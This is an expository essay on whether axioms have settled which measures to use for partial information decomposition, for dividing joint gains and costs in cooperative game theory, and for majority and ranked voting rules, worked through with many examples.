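- Monotonicity: adding a source never increases redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new source includes everything in one of the existing sources.

These axioms allow many measures. Williams and Beer chose

I_min = Σₜ p(t) × minᵢ I(Sᵢ; t),

where I(Sᵢ; t) is how informative source i is about the particular outcome t. For each outcome, the formula takes the less informative source, and then it averages over the outcomes.

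I_min soon drew criticism over a simple example called the two-bit copy. The sources are two independent coin tosses, and the target is the pair of results. Each possible pair has a probability of 1/4 at the start, and learning either toss raises the actual pair's probability to 1/2, which is 1 bit of information. I_min compares only the amounts of information the sources provide about each pair, so it finds 1 bit of redundancy. Critics objected that the sources have nothing in common, since one reveals only the first toss and the other only the second.

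Williams and Beer's axioms don't settle the matter, since they only require the redundancy here to be between 0 and 1 bit. Three published measures give three answers:

| Measure | Redundancy | Unique to each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BROJA | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

Under BROJA, named after its authors' initials, a source has unique information if knowing it would let someone do better at some decision than knowing the other source would. Only the first source helps with a bet on the first toss, and only the second helps with a bet on the second, so all the information is unique.

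The shared exclusions measure starts from what two observers both know. If both tosses are heads, one observer knows the first was heads and the other knows the second was heads, so both know that at least one was heads. This rules out only the case of two tails and raises the probability of the true result from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits.

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, counted at least 19 approaches and found no consensus on which is best. They checked each one against about twenty proposed properties. One measure satisfied only five. BROJA satisfied the most, with 16, but it works only for two sources.

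Even the two-source case remains open. In *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) give an explicit formula for two sources and prove that it satisfies all the axioms they list. But their version of monotonicity leaves out the clause about a source that adds nothing new. Liardi and colleagues point out that the formula can therefore give unique information to each of two identical sources. Suppose both sources are the same reading of a fair coin toss, which is wrong 10% of the time. The reading provides 0.53 bits about the toss, all of which should be redundant. The formula gives 0.32 bits of redundancy, 0.21 bits unique to each copy, and −0.21 bits of synergy.

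### Three coins that don't fit into two bits

After the two-bit copy example, many researchers adopted a further axiom called independent identity, which requires two independent sources to have zero redundancy when the target is just the pair of them. This rules out I_min and the shared exclusions measure. But Johannes Rauh and colleagues showed in 2014 that a stronger version of the axiom conflicts with other popular axioms once there are three sources. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues proved that the conflict remains with independent identity itself.

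Let S₁ and S₂ be independent coin tosses, let S₃ record whether they differ, and let the target be all three. Any two sources determine the third, so the target contains only 2 bits. Each source alone provides 1 bit. If no part of the decomposition can be negative, the three sources can't each contribute a separate bit to a total of 2, so at least two of them must share information.

Any two of the sources are independent, and together they are equivalent to the target because the third adds no information. Independent identity therefore gives every pair zero redundancy, which is a contradiction.

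The argument uses three assumptions: independent identity, non-negativity, and re-encoding invariance, meaning that relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the amounts of information. Rauh and colleagues relied on re-encoding invariance without stating it. Independent identity is probably the easiest to give up, because the shared exclusions measure violates it for a reason that makes sense.

### The chain rule theorem of December 2025

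Giving up independent identity doesn't remove every conflict. Mutual information is non-negative and invariant under re-encoding, and it obeys a chain rule, under which the information about a pair (T₁, T₂) is the information about T₁ plus the information about T₂ once we know T₁. Matthias and colleagues proved in December 2025 that no decomposition can combine non-negativity and re-encoding invariance with a chain rule of this kind, even for two sources.

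Their proof again uses two independent coin tosses, S₁ and S₂. Let X record whether they differ, and let the target be S₁ and X together. We can apply the chain rule in either order.

- S₁ first: source 2 reveals nothing about S₁, so the two sources share nothing about it. Once we know S₁, source 1 has nothing more to tell us about X, so the sources share nothing about X either. The total redundancy is 0.
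- X first: neither source alone reveals anything about X, so the redundancy is 0 so far. But once we know whether the tosses differ, each source reveals S₁ completely. The sources share that whole bit, so the total redundancy is 1.

The target is the same in both cases, and only the order of its parts has changed. The proof uses just two properties of redundancy, and few people would want to give up either: a source with no information about the target shares none, and two sources that each determine the target share all of it.

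Liardi and colleagues independently proved a closely related result: the chain rule conflicts with Williams and Beer's three axioms. They explain that learning part of the target can create or destroy what the sources have in common. Mutual information doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on how one source relates to another.

Matthias and colleagues also show that any two of their three properties are compatible, so a researcher can choose which one to give up:

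| Property given up | Example of a measure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule | I_min, or BROJA for two sources | We can't find the redundancy about a complex target by adding up its parts |
| Non-negativity | Shared exclusions | Redundancy can be negative |
| Re-encoding invariance | I_min applied to one part of the target at a time | The answer depends on the order in which we list the parts |

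Negative redundancy can make sense. In the XOR example, where the target is whether two tosses differ, suppose both are heads. The two observers again know that at least one toss was heads. Only one of the three remaining possibilities has matching tosses, so their shared knowledge misleads them by lowering the probability of the true answer from 1/2 to 1/3, and the measure gives −0.585 bits. Matthias and colleagues accept this as a possible interpretation, but think that anyone who proposes a measure with negative values has to explain what those values mean.

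Liardi and colleagues entered the known theorems into an automated theorem prover to find out which sets of properties could still hold together. For two sources, keeping Williams and Beer's axioms means dropping only one of the twenty properties, the chain rule. For more sources, there are three largest possible sets, with 18, 17 and 16 properties. No existing measure has all the properties in any of these sets, so there may be further conflicts that haven't been discovered. Even a measure with all 18 properties might not be the only one.

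### The lattice theorem of April 2026

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (April 2026) argue in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* that choosing different axioms won't solve the problem. With three sources, the standard framework has 18 parts, each labelled by the groups of sources that can supply it. For example, one part is the information available either from source 1 alone or from sources 2 and 3 together. They prove that the sizes of these parts don't always determine the total information.

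The proof compares two systems. In each, the target consists of three bits, a, b and c. Source 1 contains a, source 2 contains b, and source 3 contains c. The sources also contain extra random bits, so each target bit can be worked out from the other two sources together, though neither alone gives any information about it. In one system, a, b and c are independent, so the total information is 3 bits. In the other, c records whether a and b differ, so the total is only 2 bits. But each bit is available from the same groups of sources in both systems, so Lyu and colleagues assign the same parts to both, with three parts of 1 bit each and zero for the rest. Since the parts are the same but the totals differ, no formula can calculate the total from the parts alone.

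They conclude that the labels leave out relationships between the parts, such as a and b determining c, and suggest recording those relationships explicitly.

The theorem depends on measuring each bit of the target separately. A defender of the standard framework can reject that step for the second system, because parts that add up to 3 bits aren't a decomposition of 2 bits. Matthias and colleagues similarly object to dropping the requirement that the parts add up. They argue that if unique and redundant information don't add up to all the information in a source, at least one of them can't be what its name suggests. But a defender who rejects the step has to say how to divide 2 bits among three parts that look exactly alike, or allow a negative part. The theorem makes this difficulty clear, but doesn't show that every decomposition based on the standard framework fails.

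### Why entropy succeeded

Entropy has two advantages over partial information decomposition. Its axioms are consistent and most people find them reasonable, while the properties proposed for redundancy contradict one another. Entropy also measures how far one can compress a message, a practical question that has nothing to do with the axioms.

Practical use seems to have mattered more than axioms. Shannon thought he could do without the uniqueness theorem, and when Rényi weakened its axioms, the coding theorem still identified the right entropy for compression. Researchers have proposed many axioms for redundancy since 2010, but these have mainly shown which combinations are impossible. Like the impossibility theorems for attribution, these results save people from looking for a measure that can't exist, but they don't settle which property to give up.

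But a practical meaning isn't enough by itself to settle which measure to use. BROJA and the shared exclusions measure each have one, and they give different answers for the two-bit copy because choosing a bet and finding out what two observers both know are different tasks. Rényi's entropies differ for a similar reason. Shannon's entropy became the standard partly because so many people needed to send messages efficiently, and no single use of redundancy is as dominant.

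Liardi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose a measure that suits their question. For example, someone studying how two parts of a system affect its next state may expect independent parts to share no information, which favours measures that satisfy independent identity. Someone who needs to interpret every term of the decomposition as an amount of information that could be transmitted needs a measure that satisfies non-negativity.

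A disputed measure can still be useful. Matthias and colleagues cite neural networks whose neurons learn by increasing or decreasing quantities from these decompositions. The networks learn well even though researchers disagree about what the quantities mean.

Researchers who only need to know whether redundancy or synergy is larger can avoid the dispute. The three equations above imply that

R − Y = I(S₁; T) + I(S₂; T) − I(S₁, S₂; T),

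so every measure that satisfies them gives the same difference. It is −1 bit for the XOR example, which shows that synergy is larger. For the two-bit copy it is 0, which fits both 1 bit each of redundancy and synergy and none of either.

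## Did axioms settle how to divide a joint gain?

The axioms for redundancy conflict. Cooperative game theory, which studies how people divide what they produce together, has almost the opposite problem, because most of the rivals to Shapley's value now have uniqueness theorems too, although his came first. *Axioms of invariance for TU-games* (Béal, Rémila and Solal, 2012) uses one family of axioms to characterize the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and two rules based on equal division.

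### Two measures of voting power

Suppose a committee has three members, A, B and C, with 2, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 3 votes to pass. A can pass a motion with either B or C, but B and C can't pass one without A. To turn this into a game, we give a group a worth of 1 if it can pass a motion and 0 if it can't.

In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed measuring power by the Shapley value of this game. A member's index is the probability that they turn a losing group into a winning one when the members join in a random order. A does this in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so the Shapley-Shubik index is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

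John Banzhaf, a lawyer, instead counted the winning groups that would lose if a given member left. A is critical to all three winning groups (AB, AC and ABC), B only to AB, and C only to AC. The Banzhaf value divides each member's count by four, the number of groups the other two members can form, including the empty one. This gives (3/4, 1/4, 1/4). Many users rescale these values to add up to 1, which gives the Banzhaf index, (3/5, 1/5, 1/5).

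The Shapley and Banzhaf values both satisfy linearity, dummy and symmetry, but only the Shapley value satisfies completeness. Ehud Lehrer showed in 1988 that an axiom about mergers can replace completeness. It requires that when two players merge and act as one, the merged player gets exactly what the two got in total before. Suppose B and C merge into a member with 2 votes. A and the merged member now need each other, so each gets 1/2 under either value. B and C had 1/4 each under the Banzhaf value, so merging leaves their total unchanged. Their total under the Shapley value was only 1/3, so they gain by merging.

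The merger axiom determines the shares in a unanimity game, where a group gets 1 only if all its members are present. If the group has two members, merging them leaves one player who gets 1, so each must get 1/2 before the merger. If it has three, merging two of them gives the two-member game, where the merged player gets 1/2, so those two must each get 1/4 before the merger. In general, each of t members gets 1/2ᵗ⁻¹, while the Shapley value gives each 1/t. The committee's game is the unanimity game for AB plus the one for AC minus the one for ABC. By linearity, A gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4 under the Banzhaf value and 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 under the Shapley value.

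### Influence or a share of the prize

The two theorems show that the disagreement is about whether the total should be fixed or mergers should be neutral, but they don't establish which of these a measure of power needs. In *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of the subject, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) argue that the answer depends on what one means by power. They distinguish I-power, a voter's influence over whether a motion passes, from P-power, a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide.

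Completeness makes sense for a prize, because the shares have to add up to it, but influence has no fixed total. In a committee of three, each member's vote decides the outcome in half of the cases under simple majority but only a quarter under unanimity. The Shapley-Shubik index is 1/3 for everyone under both rules, so it doesn't show that all three have less influence under unanimity. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that a committee usually decides whether to act, and that the winners can't divide the consequences among themselves.

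Shapley and Shubik claimed that any scheme other than theirs "leads to logical inconsistency". Felsenthal and Machover point out that this was false, because Shapley's proof relies on adding games, and the sum of two voting games usually isn't a voting game. Suppose a motion passes in one game if A and B both vote for it, and in another if A and C both do. In the sum of these games, the full committee is worth 2, but a coalition in a voting game can only be worth 0 or 1.

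Pradeep Dubey repaired the theorem in 1975 by replacing additivity with another axiom. It compares two voting rules with two combinations of them, one that passes a motion if either rule would and one that passes it only if both would. A member's power under the two original rules must add up to the same total as the member's power under the two combinations. Felsenthal and Machover find this "by no means compelling" as a requirement on voting power. The axiom also doesn't favour the Shapley-Shubik index over the Banzhaf value, because both satisfy it.

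Measuring influence still requires choosing a model of how people vote. If everyone votes yes or no independently with equal probability, the probability that a member's vote decides the outcome is the Banzhaf value. Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that this probability is instead the Shapley-Shubik index if all members vote yes with the same unknown probability p, and every p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For example, B's vote decides the outcome when A votes yes and C votes no, which has probability p(1 − p). The average over all p is 1/6. Felsenthal and Machover reply that this model treats the voters as clones, so the result no longer depends on the voting rule alone.

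Their own views changed as they worked this out. In 1995 they concluded that only the Shapley-Shubik index was reasonable. They rejected the Banzhaf index because a member could seem to lose power by taking over someone else's vote. Suppose a motion needs 11 votes and the members have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If the largest member takes over one of the single votes, its Banzhaf index falls from 0.478 to 0.472. By 1998 they had noticed that the member's Banzhaf value rises, from 0.516 to 0.531, before the values are rescaled to add up to 1. The member gains influence, but others gain proportionally more, so its share falls. The paradox came from the rescaling, which suits a prize but has no basis in the idea of influence.

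Banzhaf wanted to know whether weighted voting could meet the US Supreme Court's requirement, set in the 1960s, that each person's vote be worth as much as anyone else's, as far as possible. For that question, influence is plainly the relevant idea. The court later rejected weighted voting in favour of districts of equal size, and interest in the subject declined in the US. It revived in Europe when the European Union changed the voting weights in its Council of Ministers.

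No index can correct a mistake in how the game is set up. Felsenthal and Machover report that researchers almost always described the UN Security Council as if a permanent member could block a resolution by abstaining, when only a vote against it does so. The usual indices allow only yes and no votes, so they cannot represent abstention.

### The nucleolus

Another way to divide a prize of 1 among the committee members is to minimize their complaints. A group's complaint is v(S) − Σxᵢ, its worth minus what its members receive. Under the Shapley-Shubik shares, A and B get 5/6 between them but could win the whole prize without C, so their complaint is 1/6. David Schmeidler's nucleolus, from 1969, is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. For this committee it is (1, 0, 0), because any payment to C gives A and B a complaint, and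 any payment to B gives A and C one.

Arkady Sobolev proved a separate uniqueness theorem in 1975 for a close variant of the nucleolus. Its main axiom is consistency. If some players take their shares and leave, and the remaining players apply the same rule to what is left, the remaining players' shares shouldn't change.

Using this axiom requires a definition of what the remaining players can earn. Sobolev let each remaining group team up with whichever departed players it liked, as long as it paid them their agreed shares. In 1989, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell required each group to work with all the departed players and pay them what the rule would give them in a game limited to that group and the departed players. With this version, consistency leads to the Shapley value. Both solutions are therefore consistent, and the choice between them depends on how the remaining players' earnings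 are defined.

Economists have applied both rules to dividing the cost of a runway among users who need different lengths. *Airport Problems* (2014) surveys ways to do this. Suppose three airlines need runways that would cost 6, 12 and 24. They build the one that costs 24, since it is long enough for all three.

- The Shapley value divides each stretch of runway equally among the airlines that need it. All three share the first 6, two share the next 6, and one pays the last 12, so they pay 2, 5 and 17.
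- The nucleolus gives 3, 4.5 and 16.5. The airline with the smallest need would pay 6 alone and saves 3. The other two would pay 24 without it and also save 3, so neither side can save more unless the other saves less.

The Shapley division is easy to explain without game theory. Economists had proposed it for landing fees before Littlechild and Owen showed in 1973 that it was the Shapley value. Its appeal came from the structure of the costs, and the theorem later added support.

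### Bargaining

Suppose two people can agree on any non-negative payoffs (x, y) with x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 and x + 2y ≤ 2, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) derived from axioms a solution that maximizes the product xy, which gives (1, 1/2). In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived another from a different set of four axioms. Their solution gives each person the same fraction of the most that person could get. Both could get at most 1 here, so the result is (2/3, 2/3).

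The two solutions share three axioms. The players never settle on a bargain if another would be better for both, they get equal payoffs when their positions are symmetric, and the units in which we measure each person's payoff don't matter. They differ in the fourth:

- Nash requires independence of irrelevant alternatives. If some possible bargains disappear but the chosen one remains, the players still choose it.
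- Kalai and Smorodinsky require monotonicity. Suppose the possibilities expand so that, for every payoff to one person, the other can get at least as much as before, while the first person's best possible payoff stays the same. The other person must not end up with less.

For this set of payoffs, we can work through both uniqueness proofs in two steps each. Nash's argument starts with a larger set.

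1. Drop the limit x ≤ 1, which leaves the triangle x + 2y ≤ 2. If we measure y in units half as large, the triangle is symmetric, so each person gets 1 in the new units. In the old units, this is (1, 1/2).
2. Restore the limit. The bargain (1, 1/2) is still possible, so by independence the players still choose it.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's argument starts with a smaller set.

1. Take the set with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (2/3, 2/3) and (1, 0). It is symmetric, so the players choose (2/3, 2/3).
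2. Expand it to the full set. Each person's best possible payoff is still 1, and neither one's opportunities have shrunk, so by monotonicity neither can get less than 2/3. Only (2/3, 2/3) meets this condition.

Nash's solution also gives (2/3, 2/3) in the smaller set, so the second person's payoff falls to 1/2 when the possibilities expand, which is strange if the solution is supposed to be fair. On the other hand, Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives (1, 1/2) in the triangle and moves to (2/3, 2/3) when bargains that nobody chose disappear. Nash defends independence by arguing that two people who would settle on a bargain should be willing to rule out the others in advance. Critics answer that the bargains that disappear here all favour the first person, whose position is weaker without them.

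In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash used two ways to derive a solution, one from axioms and the other from a model of the negotiation. Ariel Rubinstein published an influential negotiation model in 1982, in which two people take turns making offers and lose something with each delay.

Suppose each round of delay shrinks all payoffs by 10%. The first person can keep 1 on their own turn, so the second person must offer them 0.9 to avoid a refusal, which leaves 0.55 for the second person. By the same reasoning, the first person must offer at least 0.495, and can do so while keeping 1. As the loss per round approaches zero, both offers approach Nash's solution, (1, 1/2).

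Peitler says that applied economists commonly assume Nash's solution or a generalization of it, and that several bargaining procedures lead to it. This is probably the closest bargaining theory has come to a settled choice, and both the axioms and a model of behaviour support it. But Hervé Moulin showed in 1984 that a procedure in which players bid for the right to make the first offer leads to Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution instead. Someone who knows how a negotiation works can use that knowledge to choose a solution, but an arbitrator looking for a fair outcome has no procedure to consult and still has to choose between the axioms.

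### Three ways to share a cost

Integrated Gradients came from the literature on sharing costs. It applies the Aumann-Shapley method to models, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain. *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin 1995, published in a journal in 1999) compares that method with two others. All three satisfy linearity and dummy, and their shares add up to the cost. The paper compares them on four further axioms. Three appeared earlier in versions for models: scale invariance (units don't matter), demand monotonicity (nobody pays less by demanding more) and proportionality, here called average-cost pricing (everyone pays the same price per unit if only the total demand affects the cost). The fourth, the upper bound, also applies when only the total demand affects the cost. It requires that nobody pay more than the whole cost would be if everyone demanded as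 much as that person.

The methods differ in how they raise the demands from zero. Shapley-Shubik adds one person's whole demand at a time and averages over all the orders. Aumann-Shapley raises all the demands together, in proportion. Serial cost sharing raises them all at the same speed and stops each one when it reaches its full amount. Suppose two people demand 5 and 1 units of something that costs the cube of the total, or 216, the same cubic function used earlier to compare Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value. Serial cost sharing divides this cost very differently from the other two methods.

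| | Shapley-Shubik | Aumann-Shapley | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 170 and 46 | 180 and 36 | 212 and 4 |
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demand monotonicity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average-cost pricing | No | Yes | No |
| Upper bound | No | No | Yes |

The serial shares follow a formula from Moulin and Shenker's *Serial Cost Sharing* (1992). Two units would cost 8, so the person with the smaller demand pays half of that, 4, and the other person pays the rest. Both of the other methods exceed the upper bound for the smaller demand, which is 8.

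Friedman and Moulin prove that, given linearity and dummy, each method's two axioms characterize it, except that Shapley-Shubik also needs symmetry. Scale invariance and demand monotonicity allow any weighting of the orders, and symmetry makes the weights equal. Friedman and Moulin also prove that no method can satisfy any other combination of the four axioms, such as average-cost pricing with demand monotonicity, or any three of the four.

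The failures in the table can be serious. Suppose the cost is q₁q₂/(q₁ + q₂) and both people demand 1 unit. Under Aumann-Shapley, each pays 0.25. If the first person raises their demand to 3, their share falls to 0.19, even though the total cost rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Under serial cost sharing, the shares depend on the units used to measure demand. If we measure the smaller demand in the cubic example in units a fifth as large, both demands become 5, and the shares change from 212 and 4 to 180 and 36.

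Further theorems haven't narrowed the choice. Friedman (2004) proved that all three methods satisfy a consistency axiom, so that axiom doesn't distinguish them. Koster (1998), in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, characterized a different extension of the serial rule that does satisfy scale invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite nine papers that characterize Aumann-Shapley alone, using axioms whose subjects include proportionality, monotonicity and the merging or splitting of demands. People who already prefer Aumann-Shapley or the serial rule can therefore find axioms they like that lead to their preferred method.

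### When a use favours one rule

The dispute is easier to settle for a particular use. In 1978, Billera, Heath and Raanan applied Aumann-Shapley to the cost of long-distance telephone calls at Cornell University. A telephone tariff has to charge the same price for the same kind of call, whoever makes it, and cover the bill. Average-cost pricing is nearly part of the definition of a tariff, so it was natural to choose Aumann-Shapley, the method that satisfies it.

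On a shared computer network, the users decide how much to demand, and the operator may want to protect light users from heavy ones. If the larger demand in the cubic example rises from 5 to 10, the other person's share goes from 36 to 121 under Aumann-Shapley and from 46 to 166 under Shapley-Shubik, but stays at 4 under the serial rule. The upper bound is therefore the important axiom for such a network. Demand monotonicity matters too, because without it people could reduce their bills by overstating what they need.

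These reasons don't transfer easily to attribution. A model's features don't choose their values to reduce their share of the credit, so the incentive argument for demand monotonicity mostly doesn't apply. A feature also doesn't need protection from a larger one. Scale invariance still matters, because a feature's units are usually arbitrary. That is a reason to avoid the serial rule, but it doesn't help users choose between the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients, because the corresponding rules, Shapley-Shubik and Aumann-Shapley, are both scale invariant.

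## Did axioms settle how to count votes and share out seats?

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions differ in one axiom, and each has a uniqueness theorem. Voting theory has a similar split when there are three or more candidates. When there are only two, a uniqueness theorem supports majority rule, which few people object to.

### Majority rule for two options

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, stated four conditions for a rule that turns votes for x or y into a decision:

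- Decisiveness: every combination of votes leads to exactly one result, which may be x, y or a tie.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if x is winning or tied and one voter moves towards x, then x wins.

Only majority rule meets all four conditions. Suppose two people vote for x and two for y, and the rule picks x. If everyone reverses their vote, neutrality requires the rule to pick y. But there are still two votes for each option, so anonymity requires it to pick x again. The rule must therefore declare a tie when the votes are equal. If someone who had abstained now votes for x, positive responsiveness makes x the winner, and x keeps winning as its lead grows. By neutrality, the same holds for y.

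Lecture slides by Hansen (2009), *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, give, for each condition, a rule that breaks it but keeps the other three. For example, giving one person two votes breaks anonymity, and requiring a two-thirds majority for x breaks neutrality. Many constitutions require a larger majority for amendments because their drafters wanted to favour the existing text, so they had a reason to give up neutrality.

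The theorem also agrees with practice, since almost all common voting rules reduce to majority rule when there are two options (Maskin 2024, *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*). Condorcet's jury theorem gives a separate argument for majority rule when one option is objectively correct. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three voters is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. People can therefore support majority rule whether they want a fair procedure or a correct answer.

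### Arrow's theorem

May thought that a group could handle more options by voting on each pair. The Marquis de Condorcet had shown in 1785 that this can fail. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The pairwise votes form a cycle, so they don't identify a best option.

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other procedure could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his result in its modern form. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, no procedure for combining the voters' rankings into a group ranking meets all five of these conditions:

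- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y.

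One proof works by looking for small groups of voters such that whenever all the members prefer one option to another, the collective ranking agrees. It starts with the whole electorate, which is such a group by weak Pareto, and then shrinks the group.

1. Divide the group into two parts. Let one part rank the options ABC and the other BCA, while any voters outside the group rank them CAB. Both parts prefer B to C, so the group ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above B or level with it, then A is above C, although only the ABC voters prefer A to C. If it puts B above A instead, only the BCA voters agree. So one of the two parts gets its way on one pair against everyone else.
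2. Suppose the ABC voters got their way on A against C. Now let them rank the options ACB, while everyone else puts C first. The group ranking still has A above C, by independence, and it has C above B because everyone prefers C to B. So A is above B, however the other voters rank those two. The same voters therefore get their way on A against B whatever anyone else thinks, and similar steps extend this to every pair.
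3. A smaller group now always gets its way, so we can divide it again. This ends with a single voter, who is a dictator.

### The dispute over independence

Arrow called his conditions "value judgments" and didn't regard them as beyond question. Critics most often reject independence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it surprising how little anyone has said to justify the condition. The entry describes an objection by Gerry Mackie about the US presidential election of 2000. Independence prevents the comparison between Al Gore and George W. Bush from depending on how voters would rank Abraham Lincoln, which nobody thinks should matter, but it also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

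Maskin gives the best practical reason for independence, that it prevents spoilers. In an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio; 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Under plurality rule, where the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. But Maskin considers independence too strong, because it also excludes evidence about how strongly people prefer one candidate to another.

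Arrow's other conditions can also be unsuitable in a particular case. Unrestricted domain, for example, requires a voting rule to handle every possible combination of rankings. This is unnecessary if voters judge candidates only by their position from left to right, and like them less the further they are from the voter's own ideal point. Pairwise majority voting with an odd number of voters then never produces a cycle.

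Another way out is to ask voters for grades such as "good" and "poor", and rank the candidates by their median grade. This meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades, because each candidate's median depends only on that candidate's grades. Late in life, Arrow accepted that his theorem didn't cover grading. But grading works only if voters mean much the same thing by each grade. If their standards may differ widely, a similar impossibility theorem applies.

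### Five voters and two rules

Voting theorists who keep rankings as the input and give up independence still have to choose a rule. Suppose three voters rank the candidates ABC and two rank them BCA. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other in pairwise votes.

Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed giving each candidate a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points and a second place 1. A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2, so B is the Borda winner.

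John Kemeny, a mathematician writing in the 1950s, proposed choosing the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the voters' rankings. A disagreement is one voter ordering one pair of candidates differently from the proposed ranking. The ranking ABC has 4 disagreements, because each of the two BCA voters disagrees about A and B and about A and C. BAC has 5, BCA has 6, and the other three rankings have at least 9. So the Kemeny ranking is ABC, and A wins.

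Each rule has a uniqueness theorem. H. Peyton Young showed in 1974 that the Borda count is the only way of choosing winners that satisfies four axioms:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all the candidates alike.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins.
- Cancellation: if every pair of candidates is tied in a pairwise vote, all the candidates tie.
- Reinforcement: if two separate groups of voters have at least one winner in common, the winners in the combined group are exactly those common winners.

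Cancellation excludes plurality rule. If one voter ranks the candidates ABC and another CBA, every pairwise vote is a tie, so cancellation requires all three candidates to tie. Under plurality rule, A and C tie and B loses because no one ranks B first, while the Borda count gives each candidate 2 points.

Young and Levenglick proved the corresponding theorem for the Kemeny rule in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977, published in a journal in 1978). Among rules that produce complete rankings, only the Kemeny rule satisfies neutrality, reinforcement for rankings and a Condorcet property. The Condorcet property requires, among other things, that a candidate who beats every other candidate comes first. Reinforcement for rankings applies only when two groups have a complete ranking in common.

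| | Borda count | Kemeny rule |
|---|---|---|
| Winner in the example | B | A |
| Neutrality, faithfulness and cancellation | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement for rankings | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement for winners | Yes | No |
| Condorcet property | No | Yes |

The disagreement is about the last two rows, and no rule can have "yes" in both. To see why, we can add six voters to the original five: two who rank the candidates ACB, two CBA and two BAC. These six rankings are symmetric among the candidates, with each candidate getting two first places, two second places and two third places, so any rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must declare a three-way tie. If A won among the original five, reinforcement requires A to win among all eleven. But B now beats A by six votes to five and C by seven to four, so the Condorcet property requires B to win.

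The Borda count gives 6 extra points to each candidate, so B stays ahead, by 13 to 12. The Kemeny winner changes from A to B. This doesn't violate reinforcement for rankings, because the five voters' Kemeny ranking is ABC, while the six voters' is a tie among ACB, CBA and BAC, so the groups have no ranking in common. Young and Levenglick regard the version for rankings as intuitively less demanding. That defence is reasonable if a committee needs a full ranking, but it doesn't help much if the voters are filling a single post.

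*Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) describes this failure of reinforcement as one of the two main objections to Condorcet's principle. The other is the no-show paradox, in which some voters would get a result they prefer by not voting. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner is subject to this paradox when there are four or more candidates.

### The case against B

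The Borda count has a different weakness, which the same five voters illustrate. All of them rank C just below B. If C withdraws, A beats B by three votes to two, so B's supporters can win by nominating a candidate similar to B but slightly worse. They can also win by lying about their preferences. If the two BCA voters really preferred A to C, honest ballots would give A 8 points and B 7, but B would win if they moved A to last place. When critics raised this problem, Borda reportedly replied that his scheme was for honest people.

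Maskin defends the Borda count with a new uniqueness theorem, based on a weaker form of independence that lets the group ranking of x and y also depend on how many candidates each voter places between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, unrestricted domain, continuity and a mild form of reinforcement.

The candidates in between are counted because they provide evidence of how strong a preference is. If a voter's satisfaction with each of three candidates is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap is 1/4 between neighbours in the ranking and 1/2 between first and last. Three voters then prefer A to B by an average of 1/4 each, or 0.75 in total, while two prefer B to A by an average of 1/2 each, or 1 in total, so B is the better choice on this evidence.

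That inference is much weaker if someone put C on the ballot to create the gap. Maskin shows that the new axiom rules out spoilers, but defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the result by taking first-place votes. C takes none, so the definition doesn't cover this case.

### Looking for the correct answer

In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young distinguishes two purposes of voting. It can find a fair compromise between people who want different things, or it can find the ranking most likely to be correct. Young argues that both purposes can lead to the method Condorcet first proposed in rudimentary form, and characterizes that method with a slightly weaker version of independence.

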